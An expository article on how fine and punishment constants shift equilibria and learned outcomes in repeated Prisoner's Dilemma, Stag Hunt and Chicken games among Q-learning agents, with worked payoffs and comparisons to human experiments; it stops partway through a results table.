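# How penalty sizes affect cooperation and exploitation among learning agents, and how to report sensitivity sweeps

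## Repeated games, learning agents and the constants in their rewards

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more artificial agents learn to act well in a shared environment, as Herrmann and Abel explain in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The designer of the experiment writes the reward formula, which usually contains constants that somebody simply picked, such as the penalty for selfish behaviour, the reward an agent gives up to penalise another, or the loss when two agents fail to coordinate. These constants help determine whether the agents end up cooperating or defecting, or whether one exploits the other.

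Changing a single constant can reverse the result. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, placed 40,000 learning agents on a 200 × 200 grid and had them play a public goods game. Each agent either pays one unit into each of five overlapping pots or pays nothing. Each pot is multiplied by 4.3 and shared equally among the five agents around it. An agent that never pays therefore saves 5 units a round and forgoes the 4.3 its own payments would have returned to it, a gain of 0.7. Without a fine, all the agents stopped paying within about 100 training steps. When each non-payer was fined 0.5 per paying neighbour, at no cost to anybody else, the same learners reached full cooperation in about 20 steps. The fine outweighs the gain of 0.7 once two neighbours pay. Across 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for average cooperation was 0.87 to 1.00, so some runs fell short of full cooperation.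 When the pots were multiplied by only 4.0, the same fine did not prevent cooperation from collapsing.

### Three games

Game theorists usually strip this kind of conflict down to two players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player chooses to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice, and four numbers fix the rewards. The running example here uses the most common set:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
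|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Each cell holds the agent's own reward. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other agent does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but two defectors get only 1 each, compared with 3 each for two cooperators. The order T > R > P > S defines the game. For repeated play, most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation gives each agent more over two rounds (6) than taking turns exploiting each other (5).

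Two payoff differences capture most of the information in the table. T − R, here 2, is the temptation to exploit a cooperator. P − S, here 1, is the risk in cooperating, or how much an agent saves by defecting against a defector. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) treats the two as separate parameters, which is useful because a penalty can make one negative without changing the other, and the agents are then playing a different game.

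If T falls below R, as it does when T changes from 5 to 2 in the table, the game is a Stag Hunt (R > T ≥ P > S). Agents no longer gain by exploiting a cooperator, but cooperating alone is still the worst result, so an agent should cooperate only if it expects the other to do the same. If instead P falls below S, as it does when the two lowest numbers in the table are swapped so that S = 1 and P = 0, the game is Chicken (T > R > S > P). Mutual defection is now the worst result for both agents, so an agent does better to cooperate if the other is certain to defect.

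A best response is the choice that earns an agent the most, given what the other agent does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Played once, the Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has one at mutual cooperation and another at mutual defection. In Chicken, leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise, one agent defects and the other cooperates. Exploitation is therefore an equilibrium of one-round Chicken but not of the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

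### Repeated play

Repeating a game changes the analysis because an agent can base its next move on earlier rounds. Theorists compare streams of rewards by multiplying each reward t rounds ahead by γ^t and adding the results, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation in the running example is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 30.

Suppose the other agent plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects forever. Defecting against it earns 5 immediately and at best 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14. Cooperating earns more, so two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium. With γ = 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 5.25, so the threat of permanent defection no longer deters an agent from defecting.

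Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, but it is never the only one. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, list three equilibria for pairs of agents that follow the same rule and remember only the previous round. Always defecting is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are equilibria for some payoffs and discount factors. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after any round in which both agents did the same thing and defects otherwise. When agents occasionally move at random, a single stray defection locks two grim-trigger players into defection, whereas two win-stay, lose-shift players defect together once and then return to cooperation. When several equilibria exist, which one the agents reach depends on the learning process.

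### How the agents learn

Most experiments in this field use Q-learning or something built on it. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The state is whatever the agent can observe, for instance what both players did last round, and the number estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action there. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe the usual cycle. The agent looks up its state and takes the action with the highest number, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random so as to keep exploring. It receives its reward, observes the new state s′, and corrects the one entry it has just used:

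Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate.

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and both agents cooperated last round. For that state, one agent's table holds 20 for cooperating and 19.9 for defecting. The agent defects in a random exploratory move while the other cooperates, and it receives a reward of 5. If the best entry in the new state is 18, the reward plus the discounted future value is 5 + 0.9 × 18 = 21.2, and the entry for defecting becomes 0.9 × 19.9 + 0.1 × 21.2 = 20.03. That is above 20, so the next time the agent is in this state it will defect even without exploring. With a fine of 3 on defection, the reward would have been 2, the sum 18.2 and the new entry 19.73, so the agent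 would have kept cooperating. A fine f lowers the result of each update by α × f, here 0.3. This changes the agent's choice when it changes which entry is larger, even if the agent has no understanding of the fine.

In *independent* Q-learning, each agent runs this procedure on its own table and treats the other agent as part of the environment. The 18 in the example is a good estimate only while the other agent keeps responding to defection as it has so far. But the other agent is also updating its table, and once it begins to retaliate, the same defection in the same state leads to lower rewards in later rounds. Each agent's environment therefore changes as the other learns, so the classic proof that Q-learning finds the best policy does not apply, because it assumes fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

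*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes Q-learners with no memory of past play in a two-player game. Each agent decides whether to put money into a shared pool that grows by a factor between 1 and 2. An agent always earns more in a single round by defecting, and without memory it cannot threaten to retaliate. When the growth factor is high, the agents nevertheless cooperate much of the time, which no equilibrium of the one-round game predicts. They do so in cycles in which both drift into defection, its estimated value drops almost at once, and both return to cooperating.

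A policy-gradient learner, the other common type, directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions to raise its expected reward. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version in which the probability of cooperating changes in proportion to the difference in expected reward between cooperating and defecting, so a fine on defection adds directly to that difference.

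### Penalty constants

A penalty constant is any fixed number in the reward formula that lowers an agent's reward after a given action or outcome. The term covers several different kinds of penalty.

| Constant | Symbol | Who loses | What triggers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine from outside | f | The defector | The rules of the environment |
| Fine from a peer | f | The agent under punishment | Another agent's decision to punish |
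| Punishment cost | c | The punisher | Its own decision to punish |
| Miscoordination penalty | k | Every agent that shares the reward | Actions that fail to match |

An outside fine, like the one in the grid experiment, applies automatically to every defection. In the running example, a fine of 1 lowers T to 4 and P to 0, giving the agents a new payoff table. The amount can also vary. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) had an outside planner learn what rewards and punishments to give, and in some games cooperation continued after they switched the planner off.

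When agents fine each other, the fine f affects rewards only if an agent chooses to punish. Tang and colleagues define an agent's reward as its payoff from the game, minus c for each punishment it gives and f for each one it receives, with both amounts scaled by the strength the punisher chooses. Suppose f = 3 and c = 1. An exploited agent that punishes its exploiter reduces the exploiter's reward from 5 to 2 and its own from 0 to −1. If it never learns to punish, the rewards are the same whether f is 3 or 300. Because c can affect whether the agent learns to punish, it needs a separate symbol from f.

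The miscoordination penalty belongs to games in which all the agents receive the same reward. Such rewards are in current use: Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of up to nine language-model agents on one collective result. In a minimal example two agents both receive 10 if their actions match and k = −20 if they do not. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so there is no temptation to defect, only the danger of a mismatch. (By convention k is zero or negative and enters the reward as it stands, while f and c are positive and get subtracted.)

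Game theorists traditionally call P the "punishment" payoff, but it is what each player earns when both defect, not a fine that anyone imposes. The harm that a defection does to its victim is not a fine on the defector either. In the Coin Game, a grid-world version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and one of the games that Tang and colleagues use, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, and its partner loses 2 if the coin was of the partner's colour. Increasing that loss lowers the victim's payoff S but leaves the defector's reward unchanged, so defection becomes more harmful but no less attractive.

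All of these are constants of the game. Hyperparameters, such as α and ε, are settings of the learning algorithm, and they can change the result even when the game stays the same. Weng and Lee found that in populations whose members all share one neural network, cooperation collapses as exploration increases, most severely where the payoffs strongly favour defection. Yang and colleagues report a starker contrast with no fine and a growth factor of 5.0. Their agents all defected when the entropy weight (a setting that encourages random choice) was 0.001, and all cooperated when it was 0.01. At exactly 5.0, however, an agent neither gains nor loses in a round by withholding its payment, so the algorithm was not overriding any incentive in the game. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 0.01 setting 50 times, average cooperation was between 0.40 and 0.60, so the contrast is probably largely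 due to chance.

The discount factor γ belongs to both groups. Meylahn and Schäfer list it with the hyperparameters, which is natural for a programmer because it appears in the update rule. But it also determines which equilibria the repeated game has, as the sums for grim trigger showed. A change in γ can therefore affect the results through either the update rule or the equilibria.

### Outcomes and how to measure them

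Experimenters often sort results into "cooperation" and "failure to cooperate", but the second category includes both mutual defection, in which both agents do badly, and one-sided exploitation, in which one agent gains at the expense of another that keeps cooperating or paying. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) studied two identical learners in the running example, with exactly the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each learner has one probability of cooperating after the other cooperated and another for after the other defected, and shifts both towards higher payoff. They showed that the starting probabilities alone determine whether the pair settles into mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or a stable state in which one cooperates more than the other. In strongly lopsided states the exploiter averages more than 3 a round.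 The exploited agent still averages more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, and no small change to its strategy would raise its payoff. These learners follow smooth equations and judge payoffs without error, so the result establishes that stable exploitation can exist, but is little guide to how often noisier learners fall into it. Zheng and colleagues reproduce a map for actual Q-learners that also shows unequal payoffs, mainly along the boundaries between settings that give high cooperation and settings that give less or none.

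Three measures are in common use. The cooperation rate is the share of all individual actions that are cooperative. Total reward is the sum of what the agents earn, here per round. The payoff gap is the absolute difference between their average earnings in one run. (Without the absolute value, a run in which the first agent exploits the second would cancel a run in which the second exploits the first.) For some simple patterns of play in the running example they come to:

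| Pattern of play | Cooperation rate | Total reward | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 100% | 6 | 0 |
| Mutual defection | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| One agent always exploits the other | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| The agents take turns exploiting each other | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Mutual cooperation and mutual defection, half the rounds each | 50% | 4 | 0 |

A cooperation rate of 50% fits three different patterns. Total reward can also mislead, since permanent exploitation scores 5 out of a possible 6 and looks like a near success. Only the payoff gap identifies permanent exploitation, but it does not distinguish mutual cooperation from mutual defection. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports a case of such exploitation with the same payoffs, though its agents plan ahead and are not Q-learners. A purely selfish agent played one that gave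 the other's reward a weight of 0.6 and exploited it throughout, for a gap of 5.00 per round.

Some authors count only the rounds in which *both* agents cooperate, which separates the last pattern in the table from the two above it. The share of rounds spent in each of the four joint actions is a better measure still. Meylahn and Schäfer record these shares because their agents never stop exploring and so never settle permanently. The other measures can be calculated from the four shares. Write CC for the share of rounds in which both agents cooperate, DD for the share in which both defect, and CD and DC for the shares in which only the first or only the second cooperates. The cooperation rate is CC + (CD + DC)/2, total reward is 6 × CC + 5 × (CD + DC) + 2 × DD, and the payoff gap is 5 times the difference between CD and DC.

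These formulas leave out fines and punishment costs, as do the collective rewards that Tang and colleagues plot. Including them changes the results even when the agents behave the same way. For example, with an outside fine of 3, an agent that always exploits the other keeps 2 of its 5 points, so the payoff gap falls from 5 to 2 although the exploited agent is no better off.

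## When a penalty makes cooperation an equilibrium

With an outside fine f on every defection, the payoffs in the running example become:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 − f | 1 − f |

Comparing the rows in each column gives two thresholds for the fine f. Against a cooperator, an agent does better to cooperate when 3 > 5 − f, which means f > 2. In general, the fine has to exceed T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Against a defector, an agent does better to cooperate when 0 > 1 − f, which means f > 1. The general threshold in this case is P − S.

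A fine below 1 doesn't change either agent's best response. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and the fine only lowers the agents' payoffs. At f = 0.5, for example, two defectors earn 0.5 each instead of 1. A fine above 2 makes cooperation the best response whatever the other agent does. Game theorists call this a Harmony game, and mutual cooperation is its only one-round equilibrium.

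When the fine is between 1 and 2, the game is Chicken. With a fine of 1.5, an agent that exploits a cooperator earns 3.5, which is still more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating, so it keeps defecting. Its victim earns 0 by cooperating and would earn −0.5 by defecting back, so the fine keeps it from retaliating. In both pure equilibria, one agent exploits the other.

Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. If the other agent cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns 3x on average and defecting earns 4x + 1 − f. These are equal when x = f − 1, so a fine of 1.5 gives 50% cooperation and a fine of 1.9 gives 90%. A plot of the cooperation rate against f could therefore rise smoothly from 0 to 100% between the thresholds. If each pair instead settles into exploitation, with one agent cooperating and the other defecting, the plot is flat at 50%.

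### The same fine in a different dilemma

The thresholds come in the opposite order when T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. This is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the gain from exploiting a cooperator is 1 and the saving from defecting against a defector is 2. With a fine of 1.5, an agent facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting, while an agent facing a defector earns 0 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. Each agent's best response is to copy the other, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

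| Fine on every defection | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |
| Between 1 and 2 | One agent exploits the other | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection |
| Above 2 | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |

The table lists only pure equilibria. Some common payoffs have no middle range because the two differences are equal. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) fixes both at 1, and the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, has both at 10. A rising fine on every defection changes these games directly from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Harmony, so a sweep over f would miss both Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

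The middle range also depends on how much of the penalty goes to the victim. Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, analysed a game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.6 in which an institution takes a share of the exploiter's payoff and gives part of it to the victim. Exploiting a cooperator yields less than cooperating once the institution takes more than 50%. If the victim receives 40% of the amount taken, cooperating with a defector becomes worthwhile only above 75%, so the game is a Stag Hunt between 50% and 75%. If the victim receives 80%, cooperating with a defector becomes worthwhile above 37.5%, so the game is Chicken between 37.5% and 50%. In their model, the share taken rises when defectors are common and falls when cooperators are common. With 80% compensation, it settled in the Chicken range at 4/9 (about 44%), with half the population cooperating.

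### Risk dominance

The equilibrium conditions do not determine which of the Stag Hunt's two equilibria to expect. The usual tie-breaker is risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. An action is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. In the second game above, cooperating against such an opponent earns an average of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and defecting earns (4 − f + 2 − f)/2 = 3 − f. Cooperation is therefore risk-dominant when f exceeds 1.5, halfway between the two thresholds.

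With two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the one that a wider range of starting expectations leads to. With more players, the two criteria can select different equilibria, as *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* shows by example.

### When only cooperators punish

Peer punishment gives a different table. Suppose that cooperators, and only cooperators, pay c to fine a defector:

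| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | −c |
| Agent defects | 5 − f | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when f exceeds 2, as before. But two defectors again earn 1 each, because neither punishes, and a player who cooperates against a defector earns −c. Mutual defection is therefore also an equilibrium, however large the fine is.

Cooperation is risk-dominant when 3 − c > (5 − f) + 1, which simplifies to f > 3 + c. In general, the condition is f > T + P − R − S + c, so each extra unit of punishment cost raises the required fine by one unit. With f = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but is riskier than mutual defection. With an outside fine of 3, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of the one-round game.

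An agent should cooperate if it thinks the other will cooperate with a probability above (1 + c)/(f + c − 1). When c = 1, this threshold is 2/f, which is 67% for a fine of 3, 50% for a fine of 4, and 20% for a fine of 10. The threshold never reaches zero, and each additional unit of fine lowers it by less.

Setting c = 0 is equivalent to lowering T and leaving the other payoffs unchanged. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) varies T in this way, with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and describes mutual defection as the risk-dominant equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. This is true only when T is above 2, which means a fine below 3.

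Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation*, draws the same distinction for a population that mixes two strategies, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Payoffs are 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each game ends after any round with probability 1/4. Without punishment, tit-for-tat earns more once its share of the population exceeds 1/3. A penalty that halves the payoff from exploiting a cooperator lowers this tipping point to 1/5, and one that removes the payoff entirely lowers it to 1/7. With these payoffs, a flat charge on defectors of more than 2 per game, whoever they meet, eliminates the tipping point. The tipping points are unstable, so they do not give the share of defectors who remain, as Kangas suggests. When the payoff from exploitation is removed, for example, the population moves towards full cooperation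 if tit-for-tat's share starts above 1/7 and towards full defection if it starts below.

The table for peer punishment leaves out a third option, cooperating but never punishing. This option earns 3 against a cooperator, the same as a punisher earns, and 0 against a defector, where a punisher earns −c. Agents therefore have an incentive to leave punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding (first-order free-riding is defection itself).

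Suppose nearly everyone cooperates and a share y of the population punishes defectors. A defector then earns 5 − yf on average, so cooperating earns more than defecting only while y > 2/f. With a fine of 3, more than two thirds of the population must punish. Punishing a defection lowers the punishers' payoffs but not those of the other cooperators, so the share of punishers tends to shrink until defecting earns more again. Kangas mentions punishing those who fail to punish as one remedy, but this also lowers the payoffs of whoever does it.

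### Adding repetition

In a repeated game the fine can be smaller, because the threat of losing future cooperation does part of the work. Take two grim-trigger players and an outside fine. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 5 − f once and 1 − f in every later round, which is worth 5 − f + γ(1 − f)/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ, cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ (1 − γ)(5 − f) + γ(1 − f) = 5 − f − 4γ,

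which means γ ≥ (2 − f)/4, or (T − f − R)/(T − P) in general.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates that, for the same payoffs without a fine, the threshold for γ is 1/2. At γ = 0.4, cooperation is not an equilibrium because cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 5.67. A fine of 0.5 reduces the value of defecting to 4.83, which makes cooperation an equilibrium. This is a quarter of the fine that a one-round game would need.

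The formula holds only for fines up to P − S, here 1. Under grim trigger, both agents defect forever after a single defection. If f is 1.5, each would then earn −0.5 a round, and either could earn 0 by cooperating instead. Permanent defection is no longer a best response to itself, so an agent has no reason to believe the threat of it. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. Grim trigger does not meet this requirement once f exceeds 1.

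For fines between 1 and 2, the credible threat is instead that after a defection, the victim defects forever and the offender cooperates forever. This is one of the exploitation equilibria of Chicken, so neither agent gains by deviating from it. With a fine of 1.5, the offender earns 3.5 once and then nothing, so the threat deters defection whenever γ is at least 1/7.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) penalizes retaliation to prevent collusion, which is the form of cooperation in this setting. It subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward in proportion to the difference between how the agent acts after a rival breaks the collusive arrangement and how it acts after the rival keeps to it. This makes retaliation less rewarding, so strategies that depend on it are no longer stable outcomes.

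The discount factor an agent needs also depends on how it punishes. These are the thresholds for fines of up to 1:

| Both agents play | γ must be at least | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | (2 − f)/4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | (2 − f)/3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (2 − f)/(2 + f) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The formulas without a fine come from Garrido-Merchán for tit-for-tat and from Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, for win-stay, lose-shift. Without a fine, win-stay, lose-shift is never an equilibrium in the running example, however patient the agents are. It punishes with one round of mutual defection, so an exploiter gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation at 3. Because γ must be below 1, getting the 5 first makes exploitation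 worth more. Even a small fine makes win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium for sufficiently patient agents. This matters for learning agents because, unlike grim trigger, it recovers from stray defections.

Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only in the weaker sense. Usui and Ueda exclude it because, after one defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and either could do better by forgiving.

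Even a fine above 2 does not leave a single equilibrium once the game repeats. Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, found three for pairs of agents that share a strategy and remember one round. One is unconditional cooperation and another is win-stay, lose-shift. In the third, each agent cooperates only if both have just defected, so the pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With a fine of 2.5 in the running example this averages 0.75 a round instead of 3. Yet neither agent gains by cooperating out of turn when γ exceeds 0.5, because the partner returns to cooperation only after a round in which both defect. By Komatsu's condition, the fine has to reach 4 before this equilibrium disappears for every γ. (Some of Komatsu's Q-learners did learn it, depending on how they started.)

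### Many equilibria, and which one to expect

These strategies are a small sample. By the *folk theorem*, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs is an equilibrium outcome if agents are patient enough and each gets more than it can guarantee itself. In the running example without a fine, each agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. Garrido-Merchán points out that average payoffs of 4.3 for one agent and 1.01 for the other therefore qualify. The agents get these payoffs when one exploits the other in about two thirds of the rounds and they cooperate in the rest.

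Multiple equilibria remain when defection is fined. A fine of f lowers the payoff an agent can guarantee itself from 1 to max(1 − f, 0), because an agent that defects to resist exploitation must pay the fine. With patient agents, a fine of 0.5 therefore allows equilibria in which the exploited agent averages barely more than 0.5. The same fine also lets less patient agents sustain cooperation.

Garrido-Merchán argues that an experiment that finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold of 1/2, not a property of the learning algorithm. The same caution applies to a sweep over f that crosses 1 or 2. But defection is also an equilibrium at γ = 0.6, so the threshold alone cannot explain why the agents cooperated there.

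Laboratory economists have a measure that helps. Suppose an agent chooses between grim trigger and always defecting, and believes that the other plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. The *basin of attraction of always defect* is the range of p for which always defecting is the better choice. To find its upper end, p\*, compare what grim trigger gains against a grim-trigger partner with what it loses against a defector, which is P − S in the first round only. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives

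p\* = (1 − γ)(P − S) / [R − P − (1 − γ)(T + S − 2P)]

whenever cooperation is an equilibrium, and p\* = 1 when it is not. A value of 0.2 means that an agent should cooperate if it gives the other at least a 20% chance of doing so. Cooperation is risk-dominant, in this two-strategy version of the game, when p\* is below 1/2.

For the running example with an outside fine of less than 1, the formula becomes (1 − γ)(1 − f)/[γ(3 + f) − 1]:

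| γ | f = 0 | f = 0.25 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The effect of a given fine, shown down each column, depends strongly on γ. At γ = 0.5, a fine of 0.5 shrinks the basin from 1 to a third. At γ = 0.9, which is closer to the values most reinforcement learning experiments use, the basin is already so small without a fine that the same fine can shrink it only slightly.

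The measure predicts human behaviour fairly well. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play many repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. They varied R and the probability that the game continued after each round, which corresponds to γ.

| R | Continuation probability | Basin of always defect | Cooperation in first rounds |
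|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0.16 | 85% |

Only the first row has no cooperative equilibrium, but cooperation was also rare in the second and third rows. The differences grew with experience, and late in the sessions first-round cooperation was about 6% where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 71% where it was both.

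Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) later surveyed 32 such treatments with 2,415 subjects in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found the same pattern, with a lot of variation unexplained. They also found that a larger loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, reduces cooperation. This loss does not appear in the grim-trigger condition, but it does appear in the basin formula. A fine on every defection lowers P − S, while a fine only on exploiting a cooperator does not, so the first kind should increase cooperation more even when both satisfy the equilibrium condition.

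The basin also depends on the number of players. If cooperation requires all of them, and each of the N − 1 others independently plays grim trigger with probability p, they all do so with probability p^(N−1). In one game from *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021), the basin grows from 0.33 with two players to 0.69 with four, though the payoffs are the same. The experiments confirmed the predicted effects on sustained cooperation, but less so on first moves. When subjects could exchange messages before a game in which cooperation had been below 1%, cooperation rose to 80%. The payoffs had not changed, so uncertainty about the others must have held cooperation back. A learning algorithm has no beliefs about the other players, and whether the basin predicts its behaviour is a separate empirical question.

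### What the thresholds assume

All these derivations assume the environment detects every defection, punishment always follows, and the payoffs stay fixed. The first two assumptions are easy to relax when agents care only about average reward. If a defector pays the fine with probability q, qf replaces f in every formula for an outside fine.

If the environment imposes a fine of 3 on half of all defections, the expected fine is 1.5. A fine of 3 on every defection would make cooperation the best response whatever the other agent does, but fining only half of them leaves the agents in Chicken, where one agent exploits the other in each pure equilibrium. The expected fine passes the threshold of 2 if the designer raises q above 2/3 or f above 4. Raising f to 5 makes the expected fine 2.5. But if the detector also fines cooperators by mistake 20% of the time, they lose 1 on average, the net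 fine on defection is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the game is Chicken again.

A fine of 300 with a probability of 0.5% also has an expected value of 1.5, so it gives the same equilibria. But a learning agent would defect 200 times on average before being fined once, and could meanwhile learn that defection carries no penalty.

Agents may also misread each other. Suppose two grim-trigger players with γ = 0.9 and no fine have a 5% chance each round of a false alarm that sets off permanent defection. The value V of cooperating then satisfies V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10), so V is about 23.8, compared with 30 without false alarms. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020) showed in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* that when patient players occasionally make mistakes, strategies that do well against any set of rivals cannot be unforgiving, which counts against grim trigger.

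Fixed payoffs are the hardest assumption to replace. In *From Firms to Computation* (2025), the sanction grows with each of an agent's repeated violations, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) let the payoffs shift with the share of cooperators, assuming that defection degrades a common resource. With T = 2, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, cooperation is the best response to either action while the resource is intact. Their well-mixed population still ended in full defection whenever fewer than half of its members cooperated at the start.

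## Which outcome learning agents reach

The equilibrium conditions compare complete strategies, such as grim trigger and always defecting. A learning agent starts with neither and has to learn the value of cooperating and defecting from its own rewards. At the start of training, its opponent is experimenting too.

### Why early experience favours defection

Q-learners usually begin by choosing almost entirely at random. In the running example, cooperating with an opponent that moves at random earns an average of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and defecting earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The opponent's next move does not depend on the agent's current move, so defecting does not reduce the agent's later rewards. The estimated value of defecting therefore ends up 1.5 higher than that of cooperating in every state, whatever the discount factor.

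An outside fine of f reduces this early advantage to 1.5 − f. At γ = 0.4, a fine of 0.5 is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, but agents that have met only random opponents still value defection 1 higher than cooperation.

As random moves become rarer, both agents mostly defect. An agent that tries cooperating almost always meets a defector and gets 0 instead of 1, which further lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating. If each agent explores in 10% of rounds and then picks either action with equal probability, both explore cooperation in the same round only once in 400 rounds on average. Even then, neither has learned to answer cooperation with cooperation, because the early defections lowered the estimated value of cooperating before they could learn to reciprocate.

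### Q-learners and people in the same games

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in twelve repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The payoffs were those of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment (T = 50, P = 25, S = 12, and R of 32, 40 or 48), and γ was 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 or 0.95. The human data came from 240 new participants for four of the games and from earlier laboratory studies, including Dal Bó and Fréchette's, for the other eight.

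The Q-learners remembered one round and had a learning rate of 0.15. Their exploration rate began at 100% and fell slowly enough for random moves alone to visit each Q-table entry about 20 times. Kasberger and colleagues ran each game 1,000 times. In each run, training continued until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. With the Q-tables then fixed, they measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. They repeated the experiment with a slower fall in exploration, which gave each entry about 1,000 random visits.

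None of these games includes a fine, but raising R by 8 changes T − R and R − P exactly as a fine of 8 on every defection would. The only difference is that a fine would also lower P − S, which stays at 13 here.

The table orders the games by the basin of attraction of always defect, calculated with the formula in the previous section. The last three columns show cooperation rates.

| R | γ | Basin of always defect | Q-learners, 20 visits | Q-learners, 1,000 visits | Humans |
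|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 3% | 0% | 45% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.4% | 0% | 60% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 9% | 0% | 36% |
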